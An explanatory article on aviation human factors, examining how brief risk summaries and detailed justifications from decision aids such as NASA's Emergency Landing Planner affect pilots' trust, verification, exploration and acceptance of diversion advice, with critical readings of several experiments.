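# How explanations affect whether aviation operators accept automated recommendations: brief summaries and detailed justifications

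## What counts as an explanation and what counts as acceptance

Airlines and air traffic services use software to help people decide where to land when the destination closes, how to route a flight around weather, or which of two converging aircraft should turn. Such software is a decision aid when it recommends an action or evaluates options and leaves the decision to a human. Its designers can show the advice alone or add an explanation. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, have studied whether pilots, airline dispatchers and air traffic controllers take advice more readily when they know the reason for it. The findings depend a good deal on what researchers count as an explanation and as acceptance.

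An invented case helps to fix the terms. (The airports and all the figures are made up.) An airliner is on its way to Easton at 17:30 when thunderstorms close the airport. The captain asks a decision aid for a diversion, meaning a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. The screen could show any one of these messages:

- "Divert to Norwood, runway 27."
- "Divert to Norwood, runway 27. Chance of landing at the first attempt: 90%."
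- "Divert to Norwood, runway 27. Chance of landing at the first attempt: 90%. Thunderstorms over Easton until 18:40 at the earliest. Norwood is 110 nautical miles away, 22 minutes. Weather report of 17:20: crosswind 8 knots, cloud base 1,500 feet, runway dry. Fuel on landing 2,400 kg, twice the final reserve. Westbury is 30 miles nearer, but its runway is wet and the crosswind is 24 knots. Cost: passengers reach Easton by coach, about three hours late."

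The shortest message is bare advice, which gives a recommendation without an explanation. A brief summary adds a general explanation, using one line, score or colour to give the main reason for the advice or its overall rating, such as 90%. A detailed justification gives a specific explanation, with the factors, values and reasoning that led to this recommendation for this flight, such as the weather, fuel and distance figures. A designer can also offer detail on request, with the summary on the screen and the justification behind a button.

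Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, set out the reasoning for letting operators choose whether to see the detail. Operators who ask for it presumably think it worth having, so they may read it more closely than operators who are shown it unasked. But operators then have to judge when they need the detail, and people are not always good at estimating how hard a decision is or how well they are handling it.

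These designs differ in transparency, which is how far a display lets the operator see what the automation proposes, why, and what it expects to happen. Engineers also use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for automation the operator stops noticing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls this "seeing through" automation, as when a remote-controlled robot responds so smoothly that its operator forgets the machinery in between. The paper separates this from "seeing into" automation, where the operator can inspect its workings, and only this second sense matters for advice.

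### Who receives the advice, and who can refuse it

Pilots may have only minutes to decide, as with a fire on board, or much longer. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske and colleagues, 2016) uses a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hannover in July 2000 as a case study of the longer kind. The landing gear would not retract, so the aircraft burned fuel much faster than planned, and the crew chose Vienna as their alternate. They kept to Vienna and passed up airports along the way, even after the copilot's calculations showed less fuel than expected. The engines stopped, and the captain glided the aircraft to the ground 600 metres short of the runway. The crew had had time to consider other airports, and the accident report listed their failure to develop alternatives among the causes.

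For these slower decisions, many European airlines teach FORDEC, a routine from Lufthansa and the German Aerospace Center. Hörmann (1994) presented it in *FOR-DEC* as a framework for training pilots' judgement. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, and each step has a question for the crew, from "What's the matter?" to "Is everything still ok?"

The bare advice about Norwood offers only a possible decision, the D. A crew with this training still has to work out the facts, options and risks, which may be one reason crews want more than the name of an airport.

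In the United States, the captain may refuse automated advice whatever its form, because eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, from the online federal regulations, makes the captain the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. Airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground, also have some authority. For domestic airline flights, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for preflight planning, delay and release. The dispatcher then monitors the flight and must cancel or replan it if either of them thinks it can no longer continue safely. Either can also stop a flight before it leaves, since eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* lets them sign the release only if both believe the flight is safe. A dispatcher can usually work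 through a full page of reasons before departure, but may have only a minute or two per flight once several are in the air and a storm line is moving.

Controllers tend to have the least time. Advice on separating two aircraft typically concerns a conflict some minutes ahead, and the controller has to keep watching the rest of the traffic in the meantime. The advice is only a proposal until the controller issues it as an instruction, so a controller can refuse it by issuing a different instruction.

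Formal authority does not remove the pressure to agree. According to an FAA advisory circular, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule. The board evidently thought such suggestions could do harm even though captains were always free to ignore them.

### Trust, acceptance, verification and exploration

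Acceptance means carrying out the recommended action. Experimenters often call it agreement or compliance, and they can measure it from a log file that shows, for example, whether the crew diverted to Norwood. Trust is the operator's stated willingness to depend on the aid, which researchers measure by questionnaire. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a study of NASA's emergency landing planner, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had pilots rate seven statements on a seven-point scale, including one about feeling comfortable relying on the planner's recommendations in future.

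Trust differs from acceptance. *Trust in automation*, an influential review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or the effort of using it may outweigh the benefit. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Other researchers define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to what someone or something else does, and questionnaires like NASA's follow that definition. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on trust in AI, combines the two definitions: a person weighs trust as an attitude against the perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. So a captain can think well of the diversion software in general and still be unwilling to depend on it with twenty minutes of fuel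 left.

Two other behaviours can occur between reading a recommendation and acting on it: verification, which is checking the data behind the recommendation, and exploration, which is looking at other options. Sadler and colleagues logged both. Pilots verified by opening the airport weather broadcast or the approach charts that the planner had used, and explored by asking for an evaluation or the weather of any other airport.

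An explanation can change one of these measures and not another. Suppose twenty crews get the bare advice about Norwood and twenty others get it with the 90%. Eighteen crews in each group divert there. Thirteen crews with the bare advice open Norwood's weather report first, but only six with the percentage do. The average trust rating is 4.5 out of 7 for the bare advice and 5.5 with the percentage. A researcher who counted only diversions would conclude that the percentage had no effect, while one who looked only at the questionnaires would call it a success. Both would miss that seven more crews diverted without checking the weather when they were given the percentage.

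A crew can also explore without verifying. If the screen showed 55% instead of 90%, they might believe the number and leave the weather report unopened, but still ask about Westbury. They would be accepting the software's estimate of the risk at Norwood while doubting that it had found the best airport.

### Why a higher acceptance rate is not enough

So far the advice has been good. Suppose instead that the storm has moved since the 17:20 report and the crosswind at Norwood is now 35 knots. A crew that still diverts there is accepting wrong advice, which is called overreliance. Underuse is rejecting advice that is right, as when a crew turns down Norwood on a calm evening and lands on Westbury's wet runway.

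The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper on the human use of automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, including failures to monitor it, and disuse is its neglect or underutilization. Tatasciore and colleagues use the terms more narrowly to mean accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice, which are the meanings that matter for recommendations.

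Acceptance can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. An aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and operators see them first on an old display and then on a new one with more explanation.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Right advice rejected (underuse) | 12 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
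| Overall acceptance | 74% | 92% |
| Correct responses | 82 | 80 |

Acceptance rises by 18 points and the operators do slightly worse. They may do much worse than the last row suggests, since eight fewer cases of underuse might save some coach journeys, while ten more cases of overreliance put aircraft into bad crosswinds. But if the aid had been right 98 times in 100 and the operators had kept the same habits, the new display would have produced about nine more correct responses in a hundred. The value of a rise in acceptance depends on how often the aid is right, which the acceptance rate does not show.

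The tally also makes rejection look slightly better than it is, because an operator who rejects bad advice may then choose something equally bad. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) lists this outcome in a separate row of its table of automation use and labels it an error.

Trust has the same problem as acceptance. Designers should want calibrated trust, which Lee and See describe as trust that matches what the automation can do. Chen and colleagues therefore write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency." If a display shows that an aid is working from poor data, the operator should trust the aid less, and a lower trust score on a questionnaire would then count in the display's favour.

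### What the agent is doing, why, and what to expect next

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote with unmanned vehicles and robots in mind, but their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, has become a common way of sorting the information on a display. ("Agent" here means the automation.) They adapted it from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. SAT has three corresponding levels of information about the automation:

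1. What it is doing: its current state, goals and proposed action.
2. Why: its reasoning, with the constraints it took into account.
3. What to expect next: the predicted outcome, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of the prediction.

"Divert to Norwood, runway 27" is level 1 information. The wind, the wet runway at Westbury and the storm over Easton are level 2. The 90% and the fuel on landing are level 3 because the first predicts how the landing will go and the second is also a prediction. The levels therefore don't rank information from brief to detailed. The percentage gives no reasons for the recommendation, while an equally short line such as "Norwood: dry runway, light wind" gives only reasons. Two experimenters who both compare "more" with "less" transparency may therefore have changed different kinds of information.

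In Endsley's account, full awareness builds up through all the levels, but Chen and colleagues do not require a display to support every one. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. They also expect that reading and processing additional information will add to the operator's workload, though a well-integrated display could offset some of this. Sadler and colleagues warn that giving the reasons for a recommendation may do harm if taking them in delays the decision unacceptably.

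Pilots make the same complaint about FORDEC, their own decision-making routine. Of 14 experienced airline pilots who answered a questionnaire by Soll and colleagues, eight thought it rather counterproductive when time was short or the solution was obvious. One gave the example of a fire on board that required an immediate landing at the nearest possible airport. Working through a detailed justification takes similar effort, so pilots would presumably not want one in the same circumstances.

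Researchers disagree about how well SAT has held up. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that eight of the 17 experiments in their review had used it to design displays. They also describe an earlier review of five experiments, which judged the validation of SAT and several other transparency models largely incomplete or inconclusive, partly because research teams disagreed about which information belonged to which level. The model's originators, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), maintain in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that it remains effective for shared understanding and for calibrating trust. It seems safest to use SAT to describe what is on the screen, without assuming how operators will respond.

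### Checking the advice, or being persuaded by it

If more crews divert to Norwood when the screen gives the full justification, the explanation could have worked by letting them check the advice. They read that the crosswind was 8 knots at 17:20, compare that figure with the latest broadcast, find that it still holds, and divert. Chen and colleagues ask that a display include accurate status information so that operators can make this kind of check, comparing the factors behind a plan with the known state of the system. They give an old weather report as an example of what can make a plan out of date.

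But the explanation could also have made the advice more persuasive without anyone checking it. Advice that comes with reasons seems well thought out. Wording can also have an effect even when it carries no information about whether the advice is right. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while software that used phrases such as "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones.

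Tatasciore and colleagues warn that greater transparency can make operators more likely to agree with automated advice, so that they become no better, and sometimes worse, at rejecting wrong advice. They link this to automation bias, in which a person uses the aid's output as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information and thinking it through.

An explanation can increase acceptance by helping operators check a recommendation or by persuading them without a check. When the recommendation is right, both lead operators to accept it. Operators who check should accept more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones, while operators who are merely persuaded will accept more of both. Researchers can quantify this difference with signal detection measures. If the aid never errs in an experiment, acceptance rates alone cannot distinguish checking from persuasion, and the next best evidence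 is the log of what operators verified. That log is also ambiguous, because a crew that stops opening the weather report may have found the same data in the justification or may have stopped looking for it.

A detailed justification does not guarantee that the operator can check the recommendation. If the software uses an outdated weather report, its justification will include the outdated figure. When the justification gives "crosswind 8 knots" with no time, a bad recommendation can look sound to the crew. If it also gives the time of the reading, such as "17:20", they can see how old the figure is and call up the latest weather before they commit.

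## Emergency landing advice: a risk number compared with stated reasons

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner is a real decision aid that recommends runways to the crew of an aircraft in trouble. In 2014 researchers tested whether pilots trusted it more when it showed the chance of a successful landing, like the 90% on the Norwood screen, and whether adding reasons made a further difference.

The planner's designers intended it for damaged aircraft, such as the DC-10 on United Airlines flight 232. In 1989 its tail engine failed and debris cut the hydraulic lines, so the crew had to steer with the thrust of the other two engines. NASA was developing control software to keep such an aircraft flyable. Once the crew had the aircraft under control, the planner would help them choose where to land.

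### How the planner rates a runway

Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, define risk as the number of deaths to expect, on the ground as well as on board. The planner estimates the chance of getting safely through each phase of the flight and combines the results. For a stretch of the route through bad weather it uses this formula:

P = (p × 0.9^S)^D

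Here p is the chance of keeping control over one nautical mile, ignoring weather. S is the severity of the weather, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme), and D is the distance in miles. Longer routes and worse weather lower the result. Each turn also lowers it, because starting and ending a turn adds risk.

The planner scores the approach on cloud base and visibility. A cloud base 700 feet above the altitude at which the crew must either see the runway or climb away scores 0.7, because a full score requires 1,000 feet. Visibility of two miles scores 0.6, on a scale that runs from zero at half a mile to one at three miles. The planner multiplies the two scores to get 0.42. A pilot who considers the conditions one at a time might miss that two conditions that each look tolerable can make a poor approach.

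The planner allows 40 feet of runway for each knot of speed over the ground at touchdown. An aircraft that has to land at 190 knots needs 7,600 feet in still air, but only 6,600 feet into a 25-knot headwind. The planner lowers a runway's score in proportion to any shortfall in length but gives no credit for extra length. If 6,600 feet is enough, a 13,000-foot runway scores no better for length than a 7,000-foot one. Crosswind, runway width and landing speed also affect the score.

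The designers wanted these figures to rank the options roughly and did not regard them as accurate forecasts. Their formula gives a fully working airliner about a 35% chance of getting through ten miles of light weather. Meuleau and colleagues acknowledged that their figure for extreme weather might be too low, but kept it for now because it steered the planner away from storms. They wrote that they did not intend to show pilots the numbers.

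### Long runways in bad weather

In 2010 NASA tested the planner in a full-motion airliner simulator. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes how five crews of professional airline pilots each flew 16 emergencies in damaged aircraft. On some runs the crew had the planner, which ranked the options by risk and drew a route to each. On others they had a simpler aid, such as one that ranked runways without considering the weather along the way or one that only listed nearby airports by runway length.

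The cockpit display had little room for explanation. A storyboard from Ames Research Center (2011) shows about five entries per page, each giving the airport, runway, length, distance and bearing. Two-letter codes underneath marked the significant risks, such as RL for runway length or CE for a cloud ceiling close to the minimum. A crew could see that the ceiling was a problem but had to open another page to find out how low it was.

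In bad weather, crews with the planner generally decided faster. In a few of the hardest cases, crews took more than 20 minutes with the plain list of airports but four or five minutes with the planner. In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and crews could find it without help.

Several crews headed for Colorado Springs, which had a 13,000-foot runway but also a strong crosswind and only one mile of visibility in blowing snow. Almost all of them crashed. The planner's top option had only 7,000 feet of runway but good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews who chose it generally landed safely.

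Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, took this as a reason to make risk more visible, suggesting that pilots might not have chosen such runways if they had known how high the risk was. That is plausible, but the simulator runs don't establish it. Meuleau and colleagues do not say which aid these crews were using. If it was the list of airports by runway length, the screen drew attention to Colorado Springs. Meuleau and colleagues also describe many of their results as anecdotal, since five crews are too few for firm statistics.

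Pilots who used the planner on the ground also wanted better explanations. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015), 35 airline pilots acted as remote crew members for a captain flying alone. Their ground station had a larger screen, with room for maps and some text about each option, but in 27% of trials the pilots did not indicate that they understood why the planner had picked its top option. "No clue why the recommendations were picked," one said afterwards. Another wanted to know why the planner had passed over the closest airport.

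These pilots looked at one or more alternatives in over 80% of trials, although often at only one. But the script required crews to end up with the planner's top recommendation, so Dao and colleagues could not measure whether a better explanation would have changed acceptance.

### Three displays and six diversions

Ho, Koltai and Johnson ran their experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, and a shorter journal version followed in 2016. They recruited 12 commercial pilots, ten of them captains, all with more than 5,000 flying hours. Each pilot worked through six diversions around Denver, two with each of three displays, and saw five options from the planner for each diversion.

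The data-only display showed the information the planner used, but no rating. For an option such as "CYS 27" (runway 27 at Cheyenne), the pilot could read the runway length, type of approach, distance, bearing and latest weather broadcast, and see the route on a map. The number display added the planner's estimate of the chance of success on the first attempt, for example "You have a 34% chance". In training, the researchers explained that this did not mean a 66% chance of crashing, because a crew can break off an approach and try again. Each percentage also had a colour and a category, from blue (excellent) at 90% or more to red (unacceptable) at 40% or less.

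The reasons display kept the percentage and added a rating and a short explanation for each of three phases: en route, approach and runway. One explanation read "Runway: Unacceptable – The landing crosswind is too high for a safe landing."

In three of the six scenarios, the pilot and the planner had the same relevant information. The destination had closed because of violent downdraughts, weather below the landing minimum or a disabled aircraft on the ground. In the other three, the planner lacked a vital fact. A passenger had fallen seriously ill, a windshield had shattered, or the cabin pressurisation system had failed. The pilots also saw ratings of each airport's medical, maintenance and passenger facilities, which the planner did not take into account. In training, the researchers had told the pilots that the planner had no information on the passengers' condition or the airports' resources.

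For each scenario, the pilots completed two tasks on a worksheet. They first rated the safety of all five options from excellent to unacceptable, ignoring the reason for the diversion. They then ranked the options from best to worst, considering everything, including the sick passenger or the broken windshield. Ho and colleagues compared both sets of answers with the planner's and called the match "agreement". This is a looser measure than acceptance because the pilots never had to carry out or turn down a recommendation.

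### Trust rose, and agreement rose in part

After using each display, pilots rated seven statements about trust from 1 to 7, giving a total score between 7 and 49. Average trust was higher with the number than with data only, and higher still with the reasons. The differences among the displays were statistically significant (F(2,22) = 4.92, p < 0.05), where F compares the variation between displays with the variation that remains after accounting for differences between pilots. But in pairwise comparisons, only the data-only and reasons displays differed reliably. The experiment therefore did not show that a number alone raises trust, or that reasons raise it more than a number does.

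Pilots agreed significantly more with two of the individual statements when the planner gave reasons than when it showed only data. They were more comfortable relying on its recommendations in future and keener to have it with them for a very hard task. Agreement with a statement about relying on the top recommendation "without hesitation" also rose, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

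Ho and colleagues also asked the pilots whether the planner was transparent. The answers did not differ reliably among the displays, but pilots who rated the planner as more transparent also tended to report more trust in it (r = 0.48). The report describes this correlation as significant at p < 0.01, which is possible only if the 36 questionnaires are treated as independent, although they came from 12 pilots.

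Agreement on safety ratings also rose (F(2,22) = 4.05, p < 0.05), and again only the data-only and reasons conditions differed reliably. But the rise might only mean that some pilots copied the planner's answer. The worksheet used the same five categories and percentage bands as the planner, so a pilot who saw 87% could write "good" without judging safety independently.

Pilots can't have copied the planner's ratings very often, because agreement was low with every display. Ho and colleagues measured it with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Average kappa was no higher than 0.4 for any display. Pilots tended to rate the danger lower than the planner did, and many judged an option by their own skill. One remarked, "Oh, I know I can fly this diversion no problem."

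The rank correlation between the pilots' and the planner's orderings rose from 0.338 with data only to 0.471 with the risk number and 0.583 with the stated reasons. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. On the usual formula, a pilot who swaps the planner's top two options scores 0.9, and one who moves its top option to last place but keeps the others in order scores 0. With so few pilots and so much variation among them, the increase was not statistically significant (F(2,22) = 1.12).

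The pilots were about equally sure of their own ratings and choices whichever display they had. They were also about equally confident that the planner had offered appropriate diversions, whether or not it was missing a vital fact. Yet when asked at the end which display had been most useful, all 12 chose the one with reasons. One said it had helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed.

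### Too much trust, or chance?

The overall ranking figures combine scenarios where pilots had good reason to follow the planner's order with scenarios where they had reason to depart from it. The table shows the two kinds separately. Its lower half compares each pilot's ranking with a pooled ranking that Ho and colleagues made from all the pilots' answers.

| Agreement on ranking | Data only | Number | Number and reasons |
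|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, equal information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, planner missing a fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the pooled ranking, equal information | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| With the pooled ranking, planner missing a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

With equal information, pilots moved closer to the planner when they got the number, and the reasons moved them no further. (The 0.50 is probably 0.475 rounded up, since only that value fits the report's other averages.) The differences in this row were nearly significant. When the planner was missing a fact, the number had no such effect, but agreement was higher with the reasons. So the entire overall increase between the number and the reasons, from 0.471 to 0.583, comes from the scenarios in which pilots should have been more willing to disagree.

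This is why Ho and colleagues raised the possibility of over-trust, thinking the explanation might have been too convincing. A captain with a sick passenger reads that the route is good, the approach excellent and the runway excellent. These statements are all true and sound like a complete case for the airport, but none of them concerns hospitals. The reasons could also have had the opposite effect. Unlike a bare percentage, they show the captain that the rating covers only the route, the approach and the runway, which is a reminder that it leaves out medical care.

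The data can't distinguish between these accounts, or even show that there is a real difference to explain. The differences in the missing-fact row were far from significant (F(2,22) = 0.73). The experiment produced 72 rankings, or about 12 for each cell of the table's upper half. If three of those 12 had changed from no relation with the planner's order to a perfect match, that would explain almost all of the rise from 0.16 to 0.42.

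The scenarios were also spread unevenly across the displays. A pilot might get two equal-information scenarios with one display and two missing-fact scenarios with another, so adjacent figures could come from different pilots and different emergencies. Ho and colleagues mention that the mix of emergencies may have produced the jump. A sick passenger gives a crew a stronger reason to overrule a safety ranking than a windshield repair does.

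A more basic problem is that nobody established the right ranking. If the airport with the best hospital was also the planner's second choice for safety, a sensible pilot would still largely agree with the planner, and 0.42 might be too low. If that airport was near the planner's last choice, 0.42 might be much too high. The pooled ranking, which the researchers attribute to subject matter experts, is only the typical answer of the same 12 pilots. If independent experts had drawn it up, the fall from 0.72 to 0.48 would be fair evidence of overreliance. Instead, the fall suggests that pilots given the reasons agreed less with one another. Some may have followed the planner while others did not, or they may have disagreed about how much a repair shop matters.

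The trust scores can't help either, because pilots filled in the questionnaire once per display, after both scenarios. A pilot who trusted the planner with a closed airport but distrusted it with a sick passenger could record only one opinion. Experimenters have to give operators advice that is definitely wrong and count how often they take it to test properly for overreliance, as others have since done.

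### A number with reasons, never reasons alone

The experiment compares a brief summary, the risk percentage, with the same summary plus detailed reasons. No pilot saw the reasons without the percentage, so any benefit of the third display could come from the reasons alone, from the combination, or from having more on the screen. A fourth display with reasons and no number would have helped to separate these possibilities.

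The number and the reasons also contain different kinds of information. In the SAT model, the percentage is a prediction (level 3) and the crosswind statement is part of the planner's reasoning (level 2). The reasons were brief. "The landing crosswind is too high" gives the decisive factor but not the wind speed or the limit, and a pilot who wanted to check it had to open the weather broadcast. By the definition used for Norwood, this statement falls between a brief summary and a detailed justification.

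The third display was an early case of giving detail on request. The percentage was on the page, but the three phase ratings appeared only when the pilot clicked an arrow, and each explanation only when the pilot moved the cursor over a rating. Ho and colleagues recorded the pilots' screens but did not report how often the pilots opened the reasons, so a high trust score could come from a pilot who read every explanation or from one who liked having them available.

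The data-only display was not advice without an explanation either, because it didn't show which of the five options the planner favoured. The planner normally lists its best option first, but the experiment used a random order so that pilots would produce their own ranking. The 0.338 in that condition therefore shows how far pilots happened to reach the planner's order independently. They first saw the planner's preference when the percentages appeared, so the rise in agreement with equal information may be an effect of receiving a recommendation at all, whatever explanation came with it.

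The pilots could easily read the extra text. The "flight" was a set of linked PowerPoint slides that stayed still while the pilot thought aloud, with no time limit, no aircraft to fly and no dispatcher to call. Reading the reasons took little effort under these conditions, so the pilots' unanimous preference for them is hardly surprising. The version with reasons also included the data and risk number shown in the other two versions. Sadler and colleagues later put pilots under time pressure with a related NASA planner.

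Reading stated reasons might add to mental workload even without a clock. Pilots rated their workload lowest with the number, but the difference was not significant. Ho and colleagues suggest that pilots may have relied on the percentage and examined the other data less, but the report gives no count of what pilots checked with each display. If the suggestion is right, a brief summary would reduce verification. Whether that is desirable depends on how good the percentages are, which the experiment could not test because nobody flew the approaches.

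The experiment still offers modest support for explanation in general. Pilots trusted the planner more when they had a number and could look up the reasons than when they had neither. It does not show whether a detailed justification earns more trust than a brief summary, because it found no reliable difference in trust between the two displays.

### What the pilots still asked for

Even with the reasons, the pilots wanted more information. Some of it would help them check a rating: the headwind or tailwind worked out for each runway, reports of how well aircraft were braking on it, its lighting, and their expected fuel and weight on landing. They also wanted forecasts and weather trends, which would show whether conditions were likely to hold until they landed.

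Pilots also wanted less to read. They asked for the percentages on the main page, so that they wouldn't have to open each option, and for the options in ranked order, as the real planner shows them. They also wanted a clearer display of the main reason for the planner's choice. The explanations by phase gave them three separate judgements for each of five options, but no one-line summary justifying ranking one option above another.

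They also objected to some of the wording. Where the planner described visibility as "unsafe", they preferred "at minimums", meaning that the weather was at the lowest values the rules allow for that approach. A crew can check a statement about minimums against the published approach chart, but "unsafe" gives only the software's verdict, without the standard behind it.

Finally, pilots wanted a way to tell the planner why they were diverting, whether for weather, fuel or a medical emergency. With that information and data on local hospitals, the planner could have factored the sick passenger into its ranking. The pilots would then have had less need to work out from the explanation what the planner had left out.

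## Diverting six aircraft under time pressure: what pilots checked and what they accepted

In a later NASA simulation, published in 2016, each pilot had to land six aircraft under time pressure, with advice from the planner. NASA logged which data the pilots opened, which other airports they considered and where they finally sent each aircraft.

The decision aid was the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a ground-based tool that NASA built around the risk calculation of the Emergency Landing Planner. NASA was studying whether airliners could fly with one pilot instead of two if a ground operator took over some of the first officer's work. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues point out in *Human-Automation Teaming* that this would be cost-effective only if each operator handled more than one aircraft. An operator watching several flights can't study the weather at every nearby airport each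 time one of them has to divert, so the planner estimates the risk of landing on runways within 200 nautical miles. It uses weather reports, storm radar, turbulence and icing forecasts, and the state of the aircraft, then recommends the runway with the lowest risk.

### Six aircraft, three displays

Sadler and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as ground operators. All but one had more than 10,000 flying hours. Each pilot diverted six aircraft in each of six scenarios over Colorado and the neighbouring states, for a total of 36 diversions per pilot and 432 in all.

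The three displays followed those of Ho and colleagues:

- Advice only: the recommended airport and runway, with the runway length, type of approach and distance.
- Number: the same, plus the estimated chance of success, such as 55%.
- Number and reasons: the same again, plus short reasons for the estimate.

With any of the displays, pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts, and could ask the planner to evaluate a runway it had not recommended.

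The results are easier to interpret than those of the earlier experiment. Every display named the planner's preferred runway, so differences between displays can't be due to whether pilots received a recommendation. Pilots sent each aircraft to a runway, so the logs showed directly whether they accepted the recommendation, rather than whether two rankings matched. Each scenario also appeared four times with each display, so no display had most of the hardest emergencies.

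The researchers also varied how good the best available runway was. In each scenario, three aircraft were low risk, meaning that the planner's top option had a success probability between 0.8 and 1.0. The other three were high risk, with a top option between 0.4 and 0.65. Even for these, the planner recommended the option it had calculated to be best.

The set-up was still quite different from real operations. The participants were pilots doing a job closer to a dispatcher's, and they decided without consulting a captain or a controller. Sadler and colleagues call the study only a first look at a position that does not yet exist.

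### Trust rose with explanation

Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, analysed the trust questionnaires from the same simulation. Trust was lowest with advice only and highest with the reasons, and the differences among the displays were statistically significant (F(2,22) = 4.39, p < 0.05). Neither paper reports pairwise comparisons, so this experiment doesn't show that reasons earned more trust than the number alone either. (Lyons and colleagues also count 13 pilots where Sadler and colleagues count 12, and neither paper accounts for the extra one.)

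Trust also depended on the order in which pilots saw the displays (F(5,7) = 12.44, p < 0.05). Pilots rated the advice-only display lower when they had already used a version with an explanation, so part of the difference in trust may be annoyance at losing a useful explanation. Lyons and colleagues adjusted for order in their main analysis, but with 13 pilots split across six orders, they had only about two pilots per order, too few to say much about how order affected trust.

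Each trust score again covered two kinds of case, here six diversions with a good option and six without. The logs separate the two and show that pilots treated them quite differently.

### The number reduced checking, and the reasons reduced it no further

Pilots opened the weather broadcast or approach chart to verify 62% to 65% of recommendations when the display gave only advice, compared with 28% to 44% when it also gave the number, or the number and reasons. The difference among the three displays was significant (p = 0.015) on a Friedman test, which ranks each pilot's results across the displays to test whether the ranks follow a consistent pattern.

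This supports Ho and colleagues' suspicion that showing pilots a percentage makes them verify less. A figure like "55%" contains no wind speed or cloud base, so pilots who saw only the number and left the weather closed had not seen that data and were relying on the planner to have read it correctly.

Some pilots may have skipped checks to avoid the menus. In interviews afterwards, the most common request was for fewer menus. Many pilots wanted the weather for local airports always on view and the approach chart to appear with the recommendation. Checking took effort while other aircraft were waiting, and a reassuring percentage gave pilots a reason to skip it. If the data had been visible at a glance, pilots might have checked more often with each of the three displays.

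Adding reasons to the number made hardly any difference to verification. For low-risk aircraft, the two rates with an explanation were 28% and 34%, and for high-risk aircraft 41% and 44%. Exploration was even more alike with the two displays:

| Aircraft for which pilots explored other options | Advice only | Number | Number and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

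Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons had little or no effect on whether pilots checked the estimate or looked for a better option. They could have missed a modest effect with 12 pilots, but figures as close as 38% and 37% make a large one unlikely. The logs also can't show whether pilots read the reasons. A pilot with five more aircraft to land may have read only the percentage.

When pilots had only the advice, without the planner's risk number, they explored about as often for aircraft with an excellent option as for aircraft with a poor one, and their verification rates were nearly the same. They could have opened the data to find out which aircraft were in trouble, but their behaviour suggests that they generally didn't distinguish between them. When they also had the number, they explored less where the reported risk was low (p = 0.018) and about as much as before where it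 was high.

Checking less when the planner gives a high probability is a sensible use of limited time, provided that the estimates are right. If the planner gave 90% based on an old weather report, the pilot would be least likely to check a recommendation that needed checking. Sadler and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong estimates, so the drop in verification did no visible harm in their simulation.

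### Believing the estimate but still looking around

For high-risk aircraft, verification fell from 65% with advice only to 41% or 44% with an explanation, while exploration stayed above 70%. Pilots seem to have believed the planner when it put the chance of landing at, say, 50%, but they were less ready to believe that no other option offered a better chance.

Sadler and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis they formed after seeing the data, and they do not explain why pilots would trust one half of the planner's work and not the other. But a pilot could behave this way without having a low opinion of the planner. The pilot can confirm that Norwood has a 50% chance of success by opening its weather report, but can test whether Norwood is the best option only by looking at the other airports in range.

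The possible gain from looking for another airport also depends on Norwood's score. If Norwood scores 90%, no other airport can beat it by more than 10 points, while at 50% another could beat it by up to 50. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a one in five chance that the planner has overlooked a better airport, and that a better airport would typically close half the gap to 100%. The expected gain from looking is then 1 point at 90% (0.2 × 0.5 × 10) and 5 points at 50% (0.2 × 0.5 × 50). With the same doubts about the planner, the same minute of searching is worth five times as much at 50%, but only if the pilot believes that score.

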